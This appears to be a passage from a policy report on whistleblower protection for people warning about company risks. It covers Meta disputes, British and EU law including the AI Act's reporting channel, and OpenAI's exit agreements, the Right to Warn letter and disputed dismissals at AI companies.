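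Baig could point to a clear legal duty in the 2019 settlement, but section 806 does not cover breaches of FTC orders. He therefore had to argue that he had reported a fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case in March 2026. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he had reported a breach of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity risks, or shown the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, the safeguards that listed companies must keep over their books and assets, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

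The ruling did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure or why Meta had fired him, and it left him free to amend his claim. By late October 2026, his claim was in its fourth version. Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, arguing that he was repeating failed theories and had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

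Haugen's lawyers and Baig both relied on laws about investors, but for different purposes. Haugen had already left the company, so she needed a government agency that would accept her documents. Baig needed a court to find that his reports fell within one of the categories in section 806. A security engineer who describes a problem in technical terms may therefore be unprotected, even if the report is accurate and useful.

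### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams had signed the kind of agreement that Zhang refused. She worked on Facebook's public policy from 2011 until August 2017, when the company fired her. According to Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) against Meta, she was then gathering evidence that her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. The company said at the time that its investigation had cleared him.

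By her account, she was recovering from serious complications of childbirth, had two young children, and had lost unvested shares that would now be worth about $8 million. The severance agreement let her keep her health insurance and claim more than $300,000 in work expenses she had paid herself. In return, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company or its staff, and to take disputes to private arbitration. She says Meta never paid most of the expenses.

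In April 2024 she sent the SEC a 78-page report alleging that Facebook had offered the Chinese government access to users' data and had misled Congress about its dealings with China. She then wrote a memoir, *Careless People*, which also describes the company showing beauty advertisements to teenage girls just after they had deleted photographs of themselves. Meta began arbitration on 7 March 2025, four days before the book came out in the United States.

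The emergency arbitrator held a hearing without Wynn-Williams. She says Meta had sent the notice to an email address that no longer worked. Insurance Journal reported the arbitrator's view that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. He had no power over the publishers, who had not signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and to make no critical comments about Meta, even if she believed they were true. He preserved some exceptions in the severance agreement, but did not decide whether anything in the book was false or disparaging.

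The order has also affected her contact with lawmakers. Nine days before she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, the arbitrator suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they might repeat her criticisms in public. Her British publisher, Pan Macmillan, writes in *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* that the order has barred her from any engagement with the UK Parliament.

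In March 2026 Meta accused her of violating the order by appearing at British events about subjects such as AI and digital warfare. According to her complaint, Meta based the accusation on other people mentioning the company or the book, or holding up a copy, and did not claim that she had mentioned either herself. It asked for $1,500 for each violation, its legal fees and any income from the events, in addition to the $50,000 it was already seeking for each alleged breach of the severance agreement. In May she sat on stage at the Hay literary festival without speaking.

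Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She argues that the order is invalid because a 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment keep their disputes out of arbitration, because she signed under duress, and because the order violates her right to free speech (Ortutay, 2026). At a hearing in August, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payment, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Meta maintains that it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", that the book contains false claims, and that her lawsuit is a ploy to sell more copies.

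The order was still in force in early December 2026. In *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), Wynn-Williams describes rehearsing sentences before she says them because she fears that a word will bring another legal letter. Meta never had to prove that she had lied, which a libel case would have required. A private arbitrator could grant in five days an order that a US court would very rarely issue before a trial.

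### California's Silenced No More Act

California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect on 1 January 2022, limits the kind of clause that Wynn-Williams signed. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Facebook employee and a friend of Wynn-Williams's, helped to pass it. The Act bars employers from using a severance agreement to stop a worker from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", and makes any term that does so unenforceable. It defines this as information about harassment, discrimination or any other conduct that the worker has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. It also restricts non-disparagement agreements that employers require as a condition of a job, a raise or a bonus.

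A company can still keep the amount of a severance payment secret. It can also protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

Wynn-Williams signed her severance agreement in 2017, more than four years before the Act took effect. She relies instead on a statement Meta made to its shareholders in 2022. A group of non-profits, including her own, had asked Meta to commit to following the Act, and the board replied that Meta did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams argues that Meta therefore cannot enforce such a clause against her. Meta could answer that the statement described its current employment agreements, not a severance agreement from 2017.

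Even if the Act had applied, it would have covered only part of what she wanted to say. The legislature intended it to protect accounts like hers of harassment by a supervisor. The advertisements shown to unhappy teenagers are much harder to fit into it, because the harm happened to users outside the workplace and the practice may have been legal. Zhang's evidence about fake accounts and Haugen's about Instagram would raise the same problem. The British government's current proposals on NDAs also concentrate on crime and workplace harassment. In Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), Wynn-Williams calls for them to go further so that people inside AI companies can speak.

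In variant A, the Act would do little for the employee who knows of the withheld test result. The company has broken no law by keeping the result private, so it could enforce a severance agreement that forbids the employee to mention it. In variant B, the employee could reasonably believe that the company had unlawfully deceived its customers, and "any other conduct" might cover that deception. A court could decide either way, because the company would reply that it made the false statement to the market, not in the workplace, and that the test record is a trade secret.

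The Act would not help the contracted evaluator, because these provisions protect employees. It limits what a company can forbid people to say, but it would not give an employee dismissed for reporting the result their job back. That employee would need another law for protection against retaliation.

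## European and British protection, from 1998 to the AI Act

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, in force since July 1999, protects private-sector staff who report a danger to health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. A 2019 European Union directive protects more people and shields them from more kinds of lawsuit, but only when they report breaches of EU law. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

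### The Public Interest Disclosure Act

Parliament passed the 1998 Act after several disasters that staff had foreseen. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge because it had sailed with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had mocked the request. International rules did not require such lights until after the disaster, so a law that protected only reports of lawbreaking might not have helped the captains.

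Under the Act, workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The original list has six: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The health or safety entry covers danger to any individual, including customers and strangers as well as colleagues. George Geary and Jeffrey Wigand could both have relied on it.

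A future danger qualifies only if it is "likely". In *Kraus v. Penson* (2004), which concerned a future breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If tribunals read the health and safety entry the same way, a worker who warns of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could have difficulty qualifying for protection. The worker could reply that the Act requires that people are likely to be in danger, not that they are likely to be hurt, and that such a chance already puts them in danger.

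The conditions become stricter the further from the employer a worker takes a report. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief described above. A worker who goes to a recipient on the government's list must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and that it falls within the recipient's remit. The list includes members of Parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers arising from people's work. For a disclosure to the press, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the worker must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes this last requirement for an "exceptionally serious" failure.

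An employee dismissed for a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal from the first day in the job, with no upper limit on compensation. Within seven days of dismissal, the employee can also ask the tribunal to order that the salary continue until the hearing. This interim relief comes close to what the research on unemployment benefits supports, because it reduces the immediate financial loss from losing a job. But the tribunal grants it only if the claim looks very likely to succeed.

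The Act does not require anyone to investigate the danger. It also excludes disclosures that are themselves crimes, such as most leaks of official secrets. It protects "workers", which excludes people who run their own business and have the company as a client.

### Limits on NDAs in Britain

The 1998 Act makes any contract term void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. An NDA therefore can't legally stop a British engineer from reporting a dangerous product to an appropriate recipient, but the engineer may not know this. Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat MP, describes a similar problem in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (2026). Women who had reported sexual assaults at an Oxford college signed agreements that were not legally binding, yet believed they could not talk even to their doctors or therapists.

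Moran had raised NDAs with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026, and a week later Burnham announced new limits on them. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), from January 2027 victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. The law will also void confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers that would silence someone who has experienced or seen harassment at work. The government plans to set out next steps for freelancers and fans in 2027.

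The workplace rules come from the Employment Rights Act 2025, which also covers discrimination, according to *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026). The article also reports that disclosures of sexual harassment have qualified for whistleblower protection since April 2026.

These reforms will leave people who report dangerous products with weaker rights than people who report harassment. From January, a worker who sees a manager harass a colleague will be able to tell a newspaper despite a new NDA, but one who sees a dangerous test result will still have to meet the 1998 Act's conditions for going to the press. The NDA rules apply only to new agreements, and Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook employee, has asked the government to extend them to old ones.

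Moran criticises the reforms as piecemeal and wants to ban lawyers from drafting clauses that hide harassment, discrimination or bullying in any civil case. The ban would take effect before anyone signs, which would help because the problem is caused largely by people believing that void clauses bind them. It would have to be extended to cover product dangers. For now, lawyers who use NDAs improperly risk action by their regulator. The regulator's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, quoted by So, said that a client's interests are "never a justification for silencing people who have a legitimate issue to raise". That principle could apply to a lawyer who threatens an engineer over a safety report, but the engineer would get no compensation from it.

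### The EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. Britain had left the EU by then.

It covers far more kinds of people than any American law described so far: employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, and companies that the whistleblower owns. It forbids retaliation such as blacklisting across an industry and cancelling a contract for services. Cancellation is the main threat to someone who was never on the payroll.

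The Directive's material scope is narrower than that of British law. A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas listed in the Directive, such as product safety, transport, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, and the protection of personal data. Breaches of EU competition rules and fraud against the EU budget also count. But a breach includes conduct that complies with the letter of a rule but defeats its "object or purpose". Employees can also report attempts to conceal a breach and breaches that are very likely to happen, so they do not have to wait until a dangerous product is on sale.

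Whistleblowers qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within this scope. They can report to their employer or directly to a national authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Authorities must also give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

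The Directive protects a disclosure to the public in any of these situations:

- the whistleblower has already reported to an authority, directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it risks irreversible damage;
- reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

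None of the American laws on fraud offered Frances Haugen comparable protection when she gave Facebook's documents to journalists.

The burden of proof also favours the worker more. Whistleblowers need only show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". This is close to what UNODC recommends, and under it Trevor Murray would not have had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal.

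The Directive's strongest protection is its immunity from lawsuits. A whistleblower who reasonably believed that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for it in any way, including for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of confidence or disclosure of trade secrets, and can ask the court to dismiss the case on that ground. Unlike the American trade-secret immunity, the EU version also protects against claims under an NDA, and it covers disclosures to the press if the whistleblower meets the conditions for going public.

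A separate provision protects whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An employee is not liable in a civil claim for copying files they were allowed to open, but can still be prosecuted for hacking into a colleague's account. The Directive does not cover classified information or legally privileged communications.

No contract can waive these rights, and the ban expressly includes agreements to arbitrate future disputes. States must punish companies that obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits, and people who knowingly report falsehoods. The Directive creates no rewards for whistleblowers and lets each state decide whether to help them financially during a case.

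### Halet and disclosures that reveal no breach

A whistleblower who reveals lawful conduct may still have a defence under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. The European Court of Human Rights addressed such disclosures in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, that helped to show how such companies legally kept their taxes low. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg appeal court later fined him €1,000. The court reasoned that the documents gave the public too little new information to justify the harm to the firm.

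The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that the fine violated Halet's freedom of expression. It recognised that information can be in the public interest if it reveals illegal conduct, legal but reprehensible conduct, or a matter that causes serious public controversy over whether someone is harming the public interest. The case for protection is strongest for illegal conduct and weakest for matters that are only controversial. The court found that the public interest in Halet's documents, which contributed to the debate on corporate tax, outweighed the damage to PwC. It also accepted that he could go straight to the media, because the arrangements were PwC's ordinary business and an internal complaint would have been pointless.

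The reasoning fits withheld risk evidence well, since a report that a product could kill people matters more to the public than a few tax returns. But *Halet* gives workers little certainty, because the outcome depends on how judges balance the facts of each case. Protection can also come late. Halet won more than ten years after his disclosure. The Convention binds governments rather than companies, so a dismissed engineer would have to persuade a national court to read employment law in light of *Halet*, and could go to the European Court of Human Rights only after losing in the national courts.

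### Reporting breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports about infringements of the Act from 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act came into force just before that date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 87.

The amendment did temporarily reduce what staff can report. It postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in electricity networks or software that selects job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Someone who finds such a system unsafe before its duties take effect can't report a breach of them, though older laws on product safety or data protection may apply.

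It did not postpone the duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider has to prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

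The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test a model, require the provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model. The Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the Office can have a model recalled, a report to it may be more useful than one to the SEC. The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

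On 24 November 2025, the AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers. According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to a provider can anonymously send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

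AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called the channel the first of its kind in the world and noted that only three staff members receive the reports. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and had advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, though it acknowledged that the Office still had to prove it could enforce the Act. The Commission's page about the channel does not say how many reports it has received, which makes the channel's value hard to assess from outside.

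For its first eight months, the tool had no matching protection against retaliation. According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission warned at the launch that the Directive would cover reports about the AI Act only from August 2026, though some might already qualify under laws on product safety, consumers or data. AIWI argued that the AI Act is a product-safety law, which would have brought all of it within the Directive from the start. This argument now matters mainly to people whose employers retaliated during those eight months.

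### Where the protection runs out

The Office invites some reports that the law does not protect. According to AIWI, it asks for information about possible breaches and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". It may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk even if it does not suspect the provider of a breach. But Article 87 protects only people who report infringements. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule could give the Office a good reason to test the model, yet have no claim under the Directive if the company dismissed them.

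In practice, this gap may be small for the most powerful models, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is so general. An engineer who believes that a model is seriously dangerous will usually also have grounds to believe that the company has done too little about it. The gap is larger for models below the threshold and for those that a company uses only internally. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and AIWI founder Karl Koch say in their guide to the Directive that it is unclear whether reports about risks that arise solely from internal use would qualify.

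Geography is a bigger limit, because many leading AI developers are headquartered in California. An employee there can use the AI Office's tool but, as AIWI points out, gets no EU protection against retaliation. Anonymity is then the main safeguard, unless the company has also misled its investors and the employee reports separately to the SEC.

It is less clear whether the Directive protects someone who works in Paris or Dublin on an American contract. AIWI says that it protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch say that it covers staff based in the EU even if their contract is not European. The second view is more convincing, because EU rules on choice of law prevent an employment contract from removing the mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works. A company could still use the contract to start a dispute in an American court or arbitration,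 and the employee would have to pay for a lawyer there before any European judge had ruled.

Protection inside the EU also varies from country to country. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five states for adopting their whistleblower laws late, including Germany, which was fined €34 million. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found some national laws deficient in the subjects they cover and in their measures against retaliation. The delay matters because an employee generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer and has to rely on the national law. If that law lists the EU acts it covers and the list does not include the AI Act, the employer may argue that Article 87 does not protect the employee. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet named an official recipient for reports about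 AI when Koivula and Koch wrote.

Some national laws go further than the Directive requires. Irish law, like British law, protects reports of a danger to health or safety. French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest. German law is closer to the Directive and generally protects only reports of a breach. Engineers in Paris and Berlin who send the same warning could therefore get different protection.

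### The withheld test result in Europe

Suppose the company in the invented case sells its model in both California and the EU, and the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Act's preamble gives help with biological weapons as an example of systemic risk.

In variant A, the company has no duty to disclose the result to the public, even under the AI Act, but the Act does require it to reduce the risk. If the company started selling the model without adequate safeguards to beat a rival, an employee in Paris could reasonably believe that the company had breached this duty and could report it to the AI Office with full protection. If the company had added strong safeguards and told the Office about the result, leaving the result out of the public report would probably not breach the Act. The employee would then have to rely on the French law on threats to the general interest, or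 on *Halet*.

In Variant B, the same employee has a second ground for protection, because a false public statement about safety may breach EU consumer law. The company would also risk a fine if it gave the AI Office false information in reply to a formal request.

An employee in London could use the 1998 Act in either variant, because the result tends to show a danger to health and safety and the employee does not need to find a rule that the company has broken. The company would argue that an attack is not likely, and the employee would answer that selling such a model already puts people in danger. A tribunal might well accept that answer, though none has applied the Act to a risk of this kind. The employee would also need to choose the recipient carefully, since it is uncertain whether the Health and Safety Executive's remit covers what a model's customers might do.

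The Directive protects the contracted evaluator better than any of the American laws so far. It covers self-employed people and treats the cancellation of a contract as retaliation, so an evaluator in Paris who reported a breach and lost the contract could claim compensation. An evaluator in London who runs an independent business would probably fall outside the British Act. An evaluator or employee in California would not have European protection but could still send the result to the AI Office, which could demand the test record and examine the model.

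In most of these situations, the staff could also give officials the full record without breaching trade-secret law, because officials need it to check the claim and may use it only for that purpose. The risk of irreversible damage might justify going straight to the press, but the immunity covers only what someone reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. A sentence describing the result would reveal the breach, so the immunity would probably not cover publishing the technical details.

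## Warnings, dismissals and exit agreements at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to give up their right to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. No American law at the time dealt specifically with warnings from inside AI companies. Over the next two and a half years, people at several companies raised concerns in an open letter, a complaint to the SEC, a lawsuit and resignation posts on social media.

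### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI was a private company worth some $80 billion, and much of its employees' pay came as equity. Under the company's documents, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release", an agreement to give up legal claims against the company, or lose their vested equity. Staff had assumed that vested equity was theirs for good.

The exit papers also contained an NDA and a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life. Acknowledging that the NDA existed would violate it, according to the first Vox report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A former employee who had signed therefore couldn't tell a journalist that an NDA prevented them from speaking. Anyone who later broke the agreement would also lose their vested equity, which was unusual even by Silicon Valley's standards, according to IT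 Brew (2024).

People who signed the exit agreement kept equity they had already earned but got nothing new in return. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a court might have refused to enforce the agreement, but a former employee would have had to risk losing the equity to find out.

OpenAI left employees little time to get legal advice. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. Staff often have no other way to sell, so exclusion could have made his equity almost worthless to him even if OpenAI never cancelled it.

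Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected this to cost him about $2 million in equity, according to TIME. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but he was still bound by confidentiality agreements and could not freely reveal what he had seen there.

On 18 May, a day after the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published documents that made his claim not to have known hard to believe, including incorporation papers he had signed in April 2023 that let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked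 how the terms had got into the papers without his knowledge.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the company had promised not to criticise the employee in return, according to NBC Los Angeles. The release covered a majority of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company was vaguer about tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

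Existing law would have helped only some of the people who signed. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US workers' right to act together, severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. But IT Brew points out that the decision does not cover supervisors, who may know more about a company's risks than junior staff. California's Silenced No More Act would have voided the clause only for information about unlawful acts in the workplace. A former employee who wanted to say that OpenAI was releasing models too quickly would have needed the company's permission.

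Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute OpenAI's retreat to press coverage rather than the law. They are advocates, since Koch founded AIWI, which supports AI insiders, but the timing supports their explanation, because OpenAI had followed the practice since 2019 and changed it within a week of the first press report. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so other AI companies could still offer their staff similar terms.

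### The right to warn

Kokotajlo and twelve others published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

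The signatories gave two reasons why the existing protections were not enough. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". And whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

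1. **Criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. **Anonymous reports.** It will help to set up a process through which current and former employees can report concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. The process must be "verifiably anonymous", so that staff do not have to rely on a promise of confidentiality.
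3. **Open discussion.** It will let them raise concerns with the same three recipients or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. **Disclosure as a last resort.** It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle would have ended OpenAI's exit terms. The fourth is far more ambitious, because companies would have to tolerate the publication of their secrets. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should use the anonymous reporting process first, once a company has an adequate one, but they wanted staff to stay free to go public until then. A company could therefore reduce its risk of public leaks by building a good reporting process.

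These were requests, and a company that agreed to them could later change its mind. The principles also leave open who decides that a process has failed. If a board looks into an employee's concern and rejects it, the employee and the board might reasonably disagree about whether the process failed. A law can give that decision to a court, but a voluntary commitment usually leaves it with the company.

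The letter contained no new evidence of danger. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but an outsider could not tell whether the signatories were silent because of an NDA or because they had little to reveal. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems.

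### Whether warnings spread dangerous details

A common objection to a right to warn the public is that warnings can cause harm. A test record that shows a model helping someone make a pathogen may also show readers which questions to ask the model. A detailed account of a security weakness helps hackers as well as customers, and rival companies can learn from either document.

The signatories accepted much of this. Their third principle protects trade secrets, and in the fourth they agreed to avoid "releasing confidential information unnecessarily". But people can disagree about which disclosures are necessary. An employee may believe that nobody will take the warning seriously without the full record, and the muted response to the letter suggests that the employee could be right.

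Later proposals address the objection by limiting who may receive a report. The main federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, has the limits that Bullock and Arnold favour. It would protect reports of danger only if they are made to officials or inside the company. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that, "for better or worse", the bill would leave disclosures to the media and watchdog groups unprotected.

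A confidential channel answers the objection only if the official who receives the report can act on it. The signatories defended public warnings by arguing that AI companies had no effective government oversight, which left current and former employees among the few people able to hold them to account. An employee has little reason to publish a test record if an agency has the expertise to assess it and the power to delay a release, but the case for going public is much stronger if the agency can only keep the report on file.

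The objection is also stronger against some disclosures than others. A one-sentence description of the withheld test result contains no instructions. An attacker would still learn from it which model to try, so it carries some risk, particularly if the company could fix the problem within days. But customers are already using the model, and the public has no other way to learn of the danger. A law could reasonably protect the description while letting the company sue over publication of the test record.

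### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the agency's chairman asking for an investigation, and *The Washington Post* published the letter on 13 July. His law firm's press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), listed four alleged violations:

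- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though they contained violations;
- a requirement to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The complaint turned a safety concern into a question of securities law, as Frances Haugen's lawyers had done with Facebook. But the whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI had misled investors, because a contract's wording alone can violate Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports to the agency.

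OpenAI had already dropped some of the terms in May. Kohn argued that the SEC should act anyway, since it had penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its wording. He wanted the agency to inspect every OpenAI contract with an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell all past and current employees that they could report violations. Penalties under the rule had also grown. The SEC brought a record number of such cases in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

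Kohn also asked the SEC to check for breaches of a criminal provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The provision allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who deliberately harms a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. It protects anyone who makes such a report, including contractors. But the report must concern a federal crime, and a dismissed worker depends on prosecutors to bring the case.

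Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and asked for a reply by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed to each request.

Grassley also cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Several employees had admitted that the company "squeezed" the process. The motive resembles the one in the invented case, but the employees described hurried tests, not a dangerous result that the company had hidden.

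Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*), and no public penalty seems to have followed. Even a successful case would have freed OpenAI's staff only to speak to the SEC about possible securities violations, and most of the Right to Warn signatories wanted to discuss other concerns.

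### Two disputed dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. In the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch that she considered risky and had raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies.

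California's general whistleblower law protects internal complaints like the executive's, as well as reports to the government, but only if they concern a violation of law. She would need to show that she reasonably believed the launch would break a rule, such as the federal law on children's online privacy, and not just that it was unwise. California's new AI law probably would not have protected her, because it covers warnings about dangers to the public only if the danger is catastrophic.

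She would also have to answer the company's explanation. The timing supports her, but an allegation of misconduct gives an employer a separate reason to act, and outsiders cannot judge the allegation without seeing the internal investigation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed. They may well be right even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because her former colleagues can see the order of events but not the evidence.

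Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and became one of its leading engineers within months. In a lawsuit filed in a California state court in June 2026, he alleges that Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safety measures Kim proposed for the company's chatbot, Grok. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

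xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), so only Kim's account is public there. He has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. The lawsuit therefore supports his new employer's cause, though that does not make his account false.

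Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. His complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. He probably chose this wording because California's general whistleblower law would not protect a warning that Grok was merely dangerous. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he had also repeatedly raised concerns about discriminatory bias. Those concerns are easier to connect to an existing law than a general fear of catastrophe.

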